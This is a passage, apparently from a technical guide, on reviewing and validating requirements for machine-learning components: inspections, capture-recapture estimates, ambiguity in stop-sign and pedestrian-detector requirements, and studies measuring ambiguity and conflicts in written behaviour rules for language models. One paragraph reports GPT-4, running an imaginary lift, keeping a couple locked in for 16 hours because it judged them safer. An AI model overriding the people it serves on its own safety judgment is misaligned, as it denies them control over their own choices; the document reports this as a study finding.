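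The researchers derived the scenarios from the checklist, and each scenario covered only some of its items. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the gain came from having a procedure, from having fewer things to look for, or from both. Also, most of each specification was in a formal tabular notation, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to objectives in ordinary English.

Basili and colleagues tested a related method, perspective-based reading, on documents in English. Each reader takes the role of someone who will use the document and produces what that person would need from it. The tester writes tests, the designer sketches a design and the user drafts a manual. While writing each test, the tester asks whether the requirement gives enough information to identify what to test, whether another requirement would lead to a contradictory result, and whether an implementer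 could interpret it differently. A tester who tried this on SR1 would have to decide whether a sign half hidden by a tree counts, and whether the 95 per cent applies to each sign or to all frames together.

The participants were professional developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. They first reviewed documents in their usual way, then learned perspective-based reading and reviewed others. The researchers had planted 29 defects in a specification for a cash machine, 27 in one for a parking garage, and 15 in each of two for flight software. They then grouped the readers into simulated teams, with one reader from each perspective, and counted the different defects each team had found. The perspective-based teams found significantly more defects than teams using the usual method.

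This probably overstates the benefit a little. Everyone used the new method second, so some of the improvement may be due to practice. Planted defects are also limited to those the researchers thought of. Still, both experiments support giving readers different jobs, and for a learned component the jobs are easy to choose. One reader can write test cases, another can label 20 difficult images using only the written definition, and a third can list what a pedestrian may count on the car to do. SMIRK's combination of assigned perspectives and a checklist seems reasonable as long as the checklist is short and covers known omissions, such as a missing confidence threshold.

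### Reading alone before meeting

Fagan meant preparation mainly to help people understand the design, and expected them to find most of the errors in the meeting. Later evidence does not support this division. Porter and Votta counted the faults that teams first noticed in the meeting and those that an individual had found beforehand but nobody reported there, and the losses cancelled out the gains. Bruce Hungerford's 1997 survey of the research, cited in Communications of the ACM, found that inspection meetings delayed projects by two weeks on average. Doolan, by contrast, says that moderated discussion at Shell uncovered many additional defects. But Shell had no comparison group, and its figures don't measure how many findings the meetings lost.

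A team can prevent most of the losses by collecting each reviewer's written list before the meeting. It should keep the lists private until then, because readers who have heard a colleague's interpretation of a sentence find it harder to arrive at their own. Shared online documents make this easy to get wrong, since reviewers can usually see one another's comments as they read.

Reviewers of an objective have more need to meet than the fault counts suggest, because two reviewers can each find a requirement clear and still understand it differently. Neither will record an issue, so the difference appears only when they compare their interpretations. There are more systematic techniques for making this comparison.

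### Estimating what the readers missed

Separate lists also let organisers estimate how many issues nobody found. The method, capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Biologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of the fish in the lake.

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 issues and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's issues. If that reviewer finds half of all issues, the 10 they found imply a total of 20. In general,

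$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20$$

where *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of issues the two reviewers found and *m* is the number they have in common. Together they know of 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 issues, so about four remain.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all issues are equally easy to find. Reviewers with the same training tend to notice the same things, which increases the overlap. In the table, the reviewers always find 12 and 10 issues, and only the number found by both changes.

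| Issues in common | Issues known | Estimated total | Estimated to remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19 | 40 | 21 |
| 6 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| 9 | 13 | 13.3 | 0.3 |

If the document contains 20 issues and the reviewers have nine findings in common, seven issues remain undiscovered but the estimate is close to zero. The team would be most confident in its document when the review had found the fewest issues. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also conclude in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that software reviews do not fully meet the assumptions and that the estimates are too low. They propose correcting the estimates using experience from earlier inspections.

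Assigning reviewers different perspectives pushes the estimate up. If a tester and a wheelchair user look for different things, they will find few of the same issues, and the formula will give too high a total. SMIRK's reviewers had similar backgrounds but different perspectives, so it is hard to tell whether their estimate was too low or too high. A team could avoid this overestimate by having two people read from each perspective and making a separate estimate for each pair.

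According to *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections*, no model is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and the estimates are substantially too low. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, recommend giving a range rather than a single figure. For the example with six issues in common, a standard approximation gives a total of between 16 and about 25, so anywhere from none to about nine issues could remain unfound.

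The SMIRK team followed a review by Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, which reports that most studies recommend a model known as Mh-JK. This model allows some issues to be harder to find than others. In its simplest form, it estimates the total as the number of known issues plus a fraction of those that only one reader found. With two readers the fraction is a half, so the example gives 16 + 10/2 = 21. With four readers it is three quarters.

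No formula can account for issues that none of the reviewers could have imagined. If ten issues in the document can be found only by someone who knows how people in wheelchairs cross a road, and neither reviewer knows this, their lists will be the same as if those issues did not exist. A high estimate of the remaining issues is therefore a good reason to inspect again, but a low estimate is poor evidence that the objective is complete.

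### Language models as reviewers

Because a language model can read a specification in seconds, a team may want to add one to the review panel or replace the panel with it. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) tested ten OpenAI and Anthropic models on 13 requirements for a robotic device on the International Space Station. Three evaluators had first judged each requirement separately against criteria from INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineering, and then agreed on a common list of issues. Each model reviewed the set of requirements 100 times.

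In its median run, Claude Opus 4.7 found 33 per cent of the issues, or about 10 of 30. It also wrongly flagged 11 per cent of the places without an issue, which gave roughly 10 false alarms. GPT-5 found 47 per cent of the issues but had a false-alarm rate of 24 per cent. The newer GPT-5.5 found only 30 per cent. On a second set of 20 much poorer requirements, written by students, GPT-5 found 61 per cent with few false alarms. The newest of these models date from April 2026 and had only a basic prompt, so a current model with better instructions may well do better.

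The kinds of issue the models missed matter more for validation than the totals. Opus 4.7 found about half of the ambiguities, but in the median run it missed 89 per cent of the correctness issues, where a requirement does not accurately represent the need behind it. In all 100 runs it also missed the necessity issues, where nothing justifies the requirement. The published rates imply that the set contained only one necessity issue and nine correctness issues, so the correctness result is the stronger evidence. That result suggests the model judged wording better than it judged whether the wording matched the intent.

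Running a model repeatedly does not produce independent reviewers. If a hundred runs all miss the same issue, a capture-recapture estimate of the total number of issues will omit it. Assigning roles may not help much either. *Can Large Language Models (LLMs) Compete with Human Requirements Reviewers?* (2025) repeats an inspection experiment with GPT-4-Turbo in place of students, using checklist and perspective-based prompts among others. The model reported few defects, its findings varied little between prompts, and they rarely matched the sample solution. GPT-4-Turbo is an old model, but a team that gives a newer one several roles should check that the resulting lists differ.

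Using a model as an assistant has its own risks. Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, had 34 undergraduates inspect the requirements for two video games, one with ChatGPT and one without. The students were about 8 per cent less accurate at finding problems with ChatGPT, although the ranges of uncertainty overlapped, and they saved no time. Those who began without it improved by about 12 per cent between the two sessions, and those who began with it by about 7 per cent. The students used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are now old, on simple documents, and experienced inspectors might rely on the model less. Broccia and colleagues suggest bringing the model in after people have done their own inspection. This also keeps the individual lists independent, and the team can then treat the model as one extra reader.

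Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, have a model translate each safety requirement for a dialysis machine into formal logic several times, rather than asking it to judge the requirement. A second program then checks whether the translations are equivalent. If they are not, the requirement probably has more than one plausible reading, and the engineers can compare the translations to see where they differ.

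## Finding the different readings of one requirement

If two reviewers understand a requirement differently without noticing, comparing their lists of findings won't reveal the difference. The organisers have to get each reviewer to write down what they think the requirement means.

### When ambiguity does harm

Many ambiguous sentences cause no trouble because every reader understands them the same way. Chantree, Willis and colleagues called this innocuous ambiguity. They studied phrases like "architectural components and connectors", where "architectural" may or may not describe the connectors. Ambiguity is nocuous, or harmful, when readers settle on different meanings, usually without noticing.

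In *Analysing Anaphoric Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements* (2011), Yang, de Roeck and colleagues applied this distinction to pronouns. From 11 requirements documents, they picked 200 passages in which a word such as "it" or "their" could refer to at least two things. They recruited 38 computing professionals, at least 13 of whom judged each passage. All the judges took "it" to mean the prototype in "A prototype exists for this process and it will be examined for reuse". In "The MANUAL schema models the system behavior when it is in manual override mode", seven chose the schema and six chose the system behaviour.

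The researchers count an ambiguity as innocuous if the share of judges who chose the most popular meaning is above a set threshold, and as nocuous otherwise. At a threshold of 0.8, a 12–1 split is innocuous, because 12/13 is 0.92, while the 7–6 split is nocuous. (Entropy, a finer measure of disagreement, also reflects how the minority's answers are spread.) At thresholds of 0.9 and above, more than 60 per cent of the passages were nocuous. That figure probably overstates how common nocuous ambiguity is, because the researchers chose only passages with several candidates and showed the judges a sentence or two without the rest of the document.

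In one of their examples, a procedure has to convert a 24-bit image to an 8-bit image and then display "it". A customer who wants to see the 24-bit image and a developer who plans to display the 8-bit one can both sign the document, even though they expect different results. Software that picks the most likely meaning would not help, because the customer and the developer would still interpret "it" differently.

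Judges can give different answers and still read a requirement the same way. In another passage, a subsystem checks "the CCSDS parameters" and stores "these parameters" if "they" are valid. The judges split 7–7 on which phrase "they" refers to, but both phrases refer to the same parameters. An organiser who finds a split should therefore ask whether the two answers would lead to different systems.

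A review panel is much smaller than 13 people and can easily miss a rare reading, so its agreement is weak evidence that a sentence has only one reading. If one reader in ten would understand a sentence differently, a panel of four will all agree about two times in three. Even with the sentence that split the judges 7–6, four readers would all give the same answer about one time in eight.

### Four ways to bring the readings out

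The simplest technique is for each reader to restate the requirement in their own words. They should do this in writing, before hearing the paraphrase that one person gives aloud in Fagan's inspection method. Four readers who spend ten minutes on each of ten requirements will need nearly seven hours between them. The main weakness is that people copy phrases they haven't thought about. SR1 requires the detector to find stop signs in "95% of frames", and if a reader repeats those words, the others can't tell how they understood them. It is better to ask readers to write the percentage as a fraction and define its numerator and denominator, because they must then decide whether to count each sign separately or all the frames together.

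Readers can also predict the verdict on borderline cases. The organiser describes a picture or a test result, and each reader writes "pass" or "fail" before any discussion. For SR1, one case could be a junction with a stop sign on each side of the road, where the detector reports only the left one. SR1 covers "any stop sign", which one reader may take to mean at least one sign and another to mean every sign. *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification*, a handbook on ambiguity in requirements and contracts, lists "any" among the words that cause trouble.

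Real test images make good cases too. Borg and colleagues show one in which SMIRK's detector drew a box around a pedestrian but scored an overlap of 0.3, below the required 0.5. The true box was much larger, probably because a single pixel of the pedestrian was visible below the arm. Readers would have to decide whether the detector had identified this person. A dozen good cases might take half a day to prepare, and they reveal only the differences in interpretation that their writer thought of. Somebody who didn't write the requirement should write them.

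Donald Gause and Gerald Weinberg, who wrote about software requirements, proposed the ambiguity poll, in which readers privately estimate a quantity that depends on the requirement and the organiser looks at the spread. Those with the highest and lowest estimates then explain their reasoning. For SR1, a good question is how many of 1,000 stop signs a detector could miss altogether and still comply. If two readers answer 0 and two answer 50, the panel has found two readings in a few minutes.

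Estimates in a poll can differ for reasons unrelated to the wording. When asked how much it will cost to test SR1, an experienced tester and a novice may give very different figures even though they read the requirement the same way. Questions work best when the answer is simple arithmetic once the respondent has chosen a reading.

All three techniques depend on disagreement, so they fail when everyone shares the same misreading. In that case, reviewers can look for behaviour that satisfies a requirement's wording but defeats its purpose. This search requires someone who knows how detectors fail, and it has no natural end, so a team might limit it to an hour per requirement. It also turns up behaviour that other requirements already rule out. For example, a detector that never reports anything satisfies SR2, the limit on false stop signs, but violates SR1. Reviewers therefore need to consider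 all the requirements together as they search.

### SR1: 95 per cent of which frames?

Suppose a car passes 1,000 stop signs on a test drive at a steady 16 metres per second (58 km/h). Its camera takes ten frames a second, so it records 50 frames of each sign within 80 metres. The pooled reading of SR1 requires a correct detection in 95 per cent of all 50,000 frames, which is 47,500. The per-sign reading requires the detector to find each sign in at least 95 per cent of that sign's own frames, which means 48 out of 50.

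| Detector | Frames with a detection | Pooled reading | Per-sign reading | Signs missed altogether |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: never sees 50 of the signs, sees the others in every frame | 95% | Pass | Fail | 50 |
| B: misses two scattered frames of every sign | 96% | Pass | Pass | 0 |
| C: misses three scattered frames of every sign | 94% | Fail | Fail | 0 |

Detector A misses 50 × 50 = 2,500 frames, exactly 5 per cent of the total, so it passes on the pooled reading. But it misses one sign in 20 completely, and a car that relied on it could drive through those junctions without stopping. Detector C fails on the pooled reading, although it detects every sign in 47 of its 50 frames and the car would almost certainly stop each time.

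Pooling also gives more weight to signs that the car approaches slowly. A car that queues for two minutes in front of one stop sign records 1,200 frames of it, as many as it would from 24 ordinary approaches. If the detector reliably detects that sign, those frames can hide many misses on other signs.

Paterson and colleagues derive SR1 from the probability of missing "any single stop sign" and the frames needed "per stop sign", which rules out the pooled reading but doesn't quite support the per-sign reading either. Their reasoning requires both the number of frames the car needs to respond to a sign and how often it may fail to get them, but SR1 has only one number. On the per-sign reading, a single sign seen in 47 frames instead of 48 would breach the requirement, even if the detector had found a million others without a mistake.

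SR1 also has a problem in how it defines which frames to count. The detector has to find signs on the planned path, but the 95 per cent applies to frames in which "a stop sign" exists within 80 metres. Read literally, this includes frames where the only sign nearby faces a side road or stands behind the car. If a tester counts these frames as successes because there was no relevant sign to miss, the score goes up. If they make up half of all frames, a detector could miss the relevant sign in 10 per cent of the other frames and still score 95 per cent.

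Paterson and colleagues don't address this point, but the purpose is clear enough, since the car has to stop only for signs ahead that apply to it. A tester who knew this purpose would probably choose the right frames, but a contractor who received only the sentence might not.

### SR2: what 1 per cent allows

SR2 requires the probability of a false stop sign on the planned route to be below 1 per cent "in each frame". At ten frames a second, an hour of driving produces 36,000 frames, so SR2 allows up to 360 frames with a false stop sign. The danger depends on how those frames are spread over the hour.

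Suppose the braking software acts only after three detections in a row. If the false frames are evenly spaced, one every ten seconds, the car never brakes for them. If they occur at random and independently, the chance that any three successive frames are all false is one in a million, so the car brakes for nothing about once in 28 hours. But if the detector mistakes an advertising board for a stop sign, it may do so for three seconds, or 30 frames in a row. Twelve such boards in an hour would account for all 360 false frames, and the car would brake for nothing 12 times.

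The third pattern is the most likely. Paterson and colleagues give a tree and an advertising board as examples of objects a detector might mistake for a stop sign, and both stay in view for many frames. They also say that the limit depends on assumptions about the rest of the vehicle. For example, SR2 could be adequate for a car that checks every stop sign against a map. We can't fairly call the 1 per cent limit wrong without knowing those assumptions, but a team that adopts SR2 has to write them down. Otherwise it should count false signs instead of false frames, and limit those that last long enough to trigger the brakes to, say, one per 1,000 miles.

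The phrase "in each frame" also has a stricter reading. A detector with frozen weights normally gives the same output for the same image, so the probability of a false detection in any particular frame is either 0 or 1. A limit of 1 per cent on each frame would therefore forbid false detections altogether. Paterson and colleagues almost certainly didn't mean this. They probably meant an average over many frames, but then the tester needs to know which frames, because the average over a motorway drive could be low even if the rate is much higher on streets lined with advertising.

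### SMIRK's requirements

SMIRK's first numerical requirement is that the component shall identify pedestrians within 80 metres "with an accuracy of 93%". Borg and colleagues don't define accuracy in the requirement, and the rationale that follows only explains where the 93 per cent came from. The results tables show that they divided the number of correctly boxed pedestrians by the number of all images, including images with no pedestrian. The published counts for the final test data allow a comparison with two other plausible readings.

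| Reading of "accuracy" | Pedestrian detector alone | With the network that rejects unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly boxed pedestrians, out of all images | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Correctly boxed pedestrians, out of those boxed correctly or missed | 99.9% | 98.0% |
| Images with the right outcome, out of all images | about 99.7% | about 98% |

SMIRK passes on every reading, so the ambiguity did not change this verdict, but with different test data it easily could have. About 4 per cent of the images within 80 metres contain no pedestrian, so even a flawless detector could score only about 96 per cent on the reading that the team used. If 6 per cent of the images had contained no pedestrian, the complete component would have scored about 92 per cent and failed, and at 8 per cent even a flawless detector would have failed.

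Borg and colleagues partly explain the choice by saying that true negatives, the parts of an image where the model correctly draws no box, have no meaning in object detection. This is a reason to leave true negatives out of the count of successes, but not to keep empty images in the total. The second reading, recall, avoids the problem.

A reader who knows the public benchmarks might also assume that only some pedestrians count. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) criticises the common practice of scoring detectors on a "reasonable" subset of pedestrians, chosen by their visibility and height in pixels. The subset can leave out people who are in particular danger. This hardly matters for SMIRK, which has at most one pedestrian on an open road, but in a city, two testers who disagreed about the subset could reach opposite verdicts on the same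 detector.

SMIRK's limit on false alarms, 0.1 per cent "false positives per image", allows at most one false positive in 1,000 images. The wording can look like a mistake because a number of events per image is not normally a percentage. In general, an image with three false boxes could count once or three times, but SMIRK's detector returns either one box or none, so the two counts are the same. The requirement applies only when the radar has found an object less than four seconds from collision. Without that condition, the limit would allow 36 false alarms in every hour of driving. The condition appears above the list of requirements, so a reviewer who received the requirement alone would not know about it.

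The choice of images is a more serious problem. The limit is meant to prevent ghost braking, but nearly all the test images contain a pedestrian. In the final test data, the limit allows about 158 false positives within 80 metres. If they all occurred in the roughly 5,700 images without a pedestrian, the detector could mistake nearly 3 per cent of those images for a person and still pass. The team rejects the usual false-positive rate because it relies on true negatives. However, a simple rate over the images without a pedestrian would be easy to calculate here, and much closer to the hazard. (The complete component did well on this measure, since it rejected all the cubes and pyramids.)

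Borg and colleagues report spending substantial time agreeing on what their measures meant. The term "false positive" (FP) confused their own engineers. A box around a real person counts as a false positive if it overlaps too little with the true box, so newcomers asked "how can a detected pedestrian ever be a FP?" The team now uses "false positive" only for the detector's output and "ghost braking" only for what the car does. Keeping the terms separate takes almost no effort, and other teams could do the same.

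A further requirement addresses SR1's weakness. In 99 per cent of sequences of five successive images, the component must not miss a pedestrian in more than one image. This rule would give the right verdicts on the stop-sign detectors. Detector A never detects 50 of the signs, so it fails in every sequence that shows one of them. These make up 5 per cent of all sequences, and the rule allows failure in only 1 per cent. Detector C passes if its three misses per sign are at least five frames apart, because no sequence then contains more than one miss.

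Testers could divide the video into separate blocks of five images or use every run of five consecutive images. With separate blocks, two successive misses would fail a block if both fell inside it, but would fail neither block if they fell on either side of a boundary. The results tables refer to "rolling windows", which means the team used every run. This is the better choice because the result doesn't depend on where the counting starts.

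The rule still allows the component to miss some pedestrians altogether, because it pools the sequences in the same way as SR1 pools the frames. If every pedestrian appears in the same number of sequences, the component could miss one pedestrian in 100 this way and still comply. At the 3 per cent limit that the team used in its tests, it could miss three. This is far better than relying only on the 7 per cent limit for missed pedestrians, which would allow seven, but a car on real roads would also need a limit on whole encounters.

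Finally, the component must place pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their actual position. The requirement doesn't specify whether this limit applies to every pedestrian, to 99 per cent of them or to the average error. In the final test the largest error was 12.8 centimetres, so SMIRK passes on all three readings. A team with limited time can leave such an ambiguity until last, as long as it notes that the readings could give different results with a less accurate detector.

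### Rewriting SR1

To remove the rival readings of SR1, a team must make the choices that the original left open. In this invented example, a car has a top speed of 16 metres per second and a camera that takes ten frames a second. The car needs one second to respond and brakes at 4 metres per second squared on a wet road, so it stops in 16 + 32 = 48 metres. It must therefore recognise the sign by the time it is 50 metres away. Between 80 and 50 metres, the camera takes at least 18 frames, and the braking software needs a detection in 12 of them.

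- An approach is one drive towards one stop sign that applies to the car's planned path and is at least half visible to the camera from 80 metres onwards.
- An approach succeeds if the detector reports the sign in at least 12 of the frames taken between 80 and 50 metres from it. A report counts only if it meets the confidence threshold that the car uses and places the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.
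- For an approach chosen at random from drives in the operating domain, the probability of success is at least 0.999.

This version rejects detector A, which fails one approach in 20, and accepts detector C. It has nearly three times as many words as SR1, and its other drawbacks are more serious.

The team has to do much more testing. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the probability of success is at least 0.999, it needs about 3,000 independent approaches without a single failure. If one approach fails, the team needs about 4,750 in total. A detector that just meets the requirement has only a 5 per cent chance of passing the 3,000-approach test, and one that fails a tenth as often still fails the test about a quarter of the time. Repeated drives past the same sign don't count as independent. If the team wants the same assurance for each of a dozen kinds of weather, it needs about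 36,000 approaches.

The new requirement also depends on the rest of the car. If the top speed rises to 20 metres per second, the car needs 70 metres to stop. The camera then captures only five frames between 80 and 70 metres, so no detector can report the sign in the required 12. The team has to find a camera that sees further, or braking software that needs fewer detections. The old SR1 would not have revealed this problem, because a detector could still meet it at the higher speed while the car ran out of room to stop.

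Yang and colleagues point out that ambiguity is sometimes useful because it leaves room to negotiate later and keeps a team from fixing details too soon. Before anyone has chosen the camera, it may be wiser to state the purpose and mark the number of frames as undecided. The team has to settle the number before it collects test data, because it must know how many approaches to record and what counts as a success.

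The team still has to look for behaviour that satisfies the wording of the rewritten requirement but defeats its purpose. For example, a detector could report the sign perfectly until the car is 50 metres away and then lose it. Paterson and colleagues describe a database in the car that tracks objects and has to discard some because its capacity is limited. If it discards the stop sign, the car may release the brakes. The team therefore has to limit how long the detector can lose the sign during the last 50 metres, or record the assumption that the database will keep it. Signs that are more than half hidden need a separate requirement.

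After these changes, the organisers can repeat the poll with readers who have never seen the old SR1, asking how many of 1,000 stop signs a detector that only just meets the requirement would fail to report in time. They should all answer about one. A reader who answers "none" may have overlooked the 0.999, and one who asks about hidden signs has noticed that the requirement leaves them out.

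## Measuring disagreement over written rules for language models

The poll on SR1 needed only a few readers and one sentence. A behaviour specification for a language model can contain dozens of rules, and users can ask the model almost anything, so no panel of people could check every rule against every kind of request. Researchers have therefore started to use language models as readers. They give several models the same rule and conversation, ask each whether the reply complied, and look for rules on which the verdicts differ. Yang and colleagues looked for nocuous ambiguity in much the same way, but with human judges.

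Unclear rules cause additional problems for language models because the models also apply them during training. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model compares two draft replies and picks the one that better follows a principle drawn at random from a written list, called the constitution. Training then makes replies like the chosen one more likely. If the model sometimes counts hurt feelings as "harm" and sometimes counts only physical injury, it learns from contradictory judgments.

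*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) shows how far an interpretation can stray. In one example, GPT-4 ran an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. A couple wanted to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus. GPT-4 shut the doors, and 16 hours later in the story it still would not let them out, because it judged them safer in the lift.

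### Entropy for a panel of five

He and colleagues measure disagreement by entropy. If a share *p* of the judges answers "yes, the reply complies" and the rest answer "no", the entropy in bits is

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

With a 4–1 split, *p* is 0.8 and the entropy is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.72.

| Verdicts of five judges | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0 bits |
| 4–1 | 0.72 bits |
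| 3–2 | 0.97 bits |

An even split would give the maximum of 1 bit, and a single dissenter already produces almost three quarters of that. One erratic judge could make every rule look unclear, so a team should check who dissents before it rewrites any rules.

The panel of judges consisted of five openly available models: two versions of Qwen, two of Gemma and one of Llama. They applied 56 rules, adapted from the 2023 version of Anthropic's constitution, to replies from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. At least one judge dissented in more than half of the scenarios for 20 of the rules, and in more than 85 per cent for two of those. One of the two requires the reply to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality" and fair treatment, and the other to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". The average entropies for these two rules were 0.81 and 0.75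 bits, which implies that the judges split 3–2 in about half of all scenarios.

Most conversations have nothing to do with equality. A judge could fail a bread recipe because it doesn't recognise any right, or pass it because the rule doesn't apply to bread. Much of the disagreement is therefore probably about when a rule applies, not what equality means. Anthropic's original principles are used to judge which of two replies is better, so two bread recipes can tie. He et al. may have added to the problem by turning each comparison into an absolute requirement, which every reply must either meet or break.

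### Telling the judges how to read

Courts face the same difficulty and have developed conventions for reading statutes. He et al. turned 12 of these conventions into instructions for the judges. Under the "narrow" instruction, a judge applies the ordinary meaning of the words without guessing at their purpose. Under the "broad" instruction, the judge asks what a reasonable designer would have wanted the rule to achieve. Other instructions are more specific, such as treating a list as complete or assuming every word adds to the meaning.

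The researchers tried the instructions on the five rules with the most disagreement, using 5,000 scenarios.

| Rule: the reply must... | No instruction | Narrow | Broad | Lowest of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 (treat lists as complete) |
| make few assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 (broad, or read the parts as compatible) |
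| show caution | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 (read the parts as compatible) |
| desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 (every word adds something) |
| be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 (treat lists as complete) |

Nearly every instruction reduced disagreement, but no single one was best for all five rules. Narrowing the set of permitted interpretations can sometimes increase entropy, although He and colleagues argue that in principle it can't. For example, if four judges out of five agree and a restriction removes three of the four, the remaining two split evenly and the entropy rises from 0.72 to 1. The last row of the table shows a small rise of this kind, though it is within the margin of error.

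Without any instruction, all five judges leaned towards the broad reading overall, though by different amounts and not for every rule. A developer who omits the instruction is therefore still choosing an interpretation, and may change it unknowingly by switching judges. The instruction that produces the most agreement may not match what the rule's author meant, so the author should choose the instruction and then use the entropy to check whether the judges follow it consistently.

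### Rewriting the rule

The second half of the study changes the rule instead of the judges. He and colleagues simulated 12 readers by giving one judge, Qwen2.5-32B, each of the 12 instructions in turn. To save computing time, they picked only the five rules on which these simulated readers disagreed most. For each rule, they collected conversations with an entropy of at least 0.9, which means at least four of the 12 dissented.

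In the simpler version of the loop, a smaller model takes a rule and three of these difficult conversations and proposes ten new wordings. The judge scores each wording on a set of difficult conversations, and the wording with the lowest average entropy goes into the next round. The loop stops after ten rounds, or earlier if the improvement falls below 0.01. In the other version, the researchers train the smaller model by reinforcement learning, with a reward that weights agreement among the readers at 0.8 and closeness to the original text at 0.2.

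They then measured the new wordings on 5,000 other conversations. These are the ones they selected, all from the reinforcement-learning version:

| Original wording | New wording | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty | "not promote or condone" them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| "respect" everyone's privacy, reputation and property | "not infringe upon" them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
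| "respect" freedom of thought, expression and religion | contain nothing that "violates" it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| "minimize overall threats to humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce global risks" and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| "minimize long-term risks for humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The first rewrite replaces "discourage and oppose" with "not promote or condone". Readers can disagree about whether a bread recipe fulfils a duty to discourage and oppose something, but the recipe clearly obeys a prohibition on promoting or condoning it. The new wording removes the ambiguity the loop found, though it also requires less. For example, a neutral description of medieval torture passes the new rule and arguably fails the old one. Seven people scored each rewrite from −1 (the meaning had changed substantially) to 1 (it mostly hadn't). A majority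 accepted this one, with an average score of 0.43, while both rewrites about risks to humanity scored 1.

The low entropies are also weak evidence about hard cases. The final 5,000 conversations were an ordinary sample, and few ordinary replies promote torture. A rule has zero entropy if every reply satisfies it or every reply breaks it. To test whether the rewrite settles difficult questions, a team would have to measure its entropy on conversations about interrogation, slavery or prison conditions.

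The simpler loop badly distorted one rule, replacing the duty to minimise long-term risks for humanity with a requirement that every reply include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Readers can easily agree on whether a reply contains a rhyme, but the seven annotators gave this rewrite an average score of −0.86. Rewarding closeness to the original text makes such accidents less likely. However, the measure counts changed characters, so a rewrite could reverse a rule's meaning by inserting "not" and still count as close. He et al. conclude that people must review the result.

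### Conflicts between rules

Testing one rule at a time can't reveal a conflict between two clear rules. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for such conflicts using requests that set two good values against each other. They took 3,307 values that Claude, Anthropic's model, had expressed in real conversations, sampled 150,000 random pairs, and had three models write a request for each pair. They also produced versions in which the user already favours one of the two values. In one example, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting that promises, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. A reply can't fully follow that instruction and fully protect the business.

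The researchers tested twelve leading models of the time on more than 300,000 of these scenarios: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible replies for each of its two values, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). An automated step then placed each model's reply on both scales. The disagreement score is the larger of the two standard deviations across the twelve models. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold for high disagreement at 1.5, which is the standard deviation when six models score 5 and six score 2. More than 70,000 scenarios showed substantial divergence.

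They then examined the Model Spec, OpenAI's published behaviour specification for its models. Three evaluators (Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) read the complete document and judged replies from the five OpenAI models as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. A reply failed if a majority of the evaluators judged it non-compliant or ambiguous. If a specification is clear and five replies differ widely, at least one ought to comply. When all five fail, there may be no reply that satisfies every rule.

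All five models failed in 9.7 per cent of the scenarios where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7 per cent where they disagreed least. Some of the failures clearly came from the written rules. When a user asks for information that could be dangerous but also has a legitimate research use, answering conflicts with the safety rules, and refusing conflicts with the rule to "assume best intentions".

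The figures alone don't prove that the Model Spec is at fault. In a sample of 1,000 high-disagreement scenarios, all five models passed in 17.9 per cent and all five failed in 5.1 per cent. If the models failed independently, the first figure would imply a failure rate of about 29 per cent for each model, and all five would fail together in only 0.2 per cent of scenarios. The joint failures must therefore have a shared cause, which could be a contradiction in the Model Spec. But the five models come from one company, so they also have similar training and could have picked up the same bad habit. Zhang and colleagues describe examples of faulty text but don't report how many of the joint failures a fault explains. The method is therefore useful for choosing which cases a person should read first, but it doesn't give a reliable count of faults.

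Some gaps in a specification don't produce failures. A user in a dangerous neighbourhood asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, and every OpenAI model refused. Some suggested other ways to stay safe, while others only refused. The evaluators passed all the replies because the Model Spec gave them no basis for preferring the more helpful ones.

### Three evaluators and one specification

The three evaluators often disagreed with one another. Over 5,000 replies, Claude 4 Sonnet found fault with 48.1 per cent, o3 with 35.5 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 36.5 per cent. Any two of them gave the same verdict 72 per cent of the time on average. This sounds high, but some of it would happen by chance. Together the evaluators faulted about 40 per cent of the replies, so two evaluators who guessed at those rates would agree 0.4² + 0.6² = 52 per cent of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure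 of agreement among several judges, gives the share of the possible improvement on chance that they achieved:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.72 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} = 0.42$$

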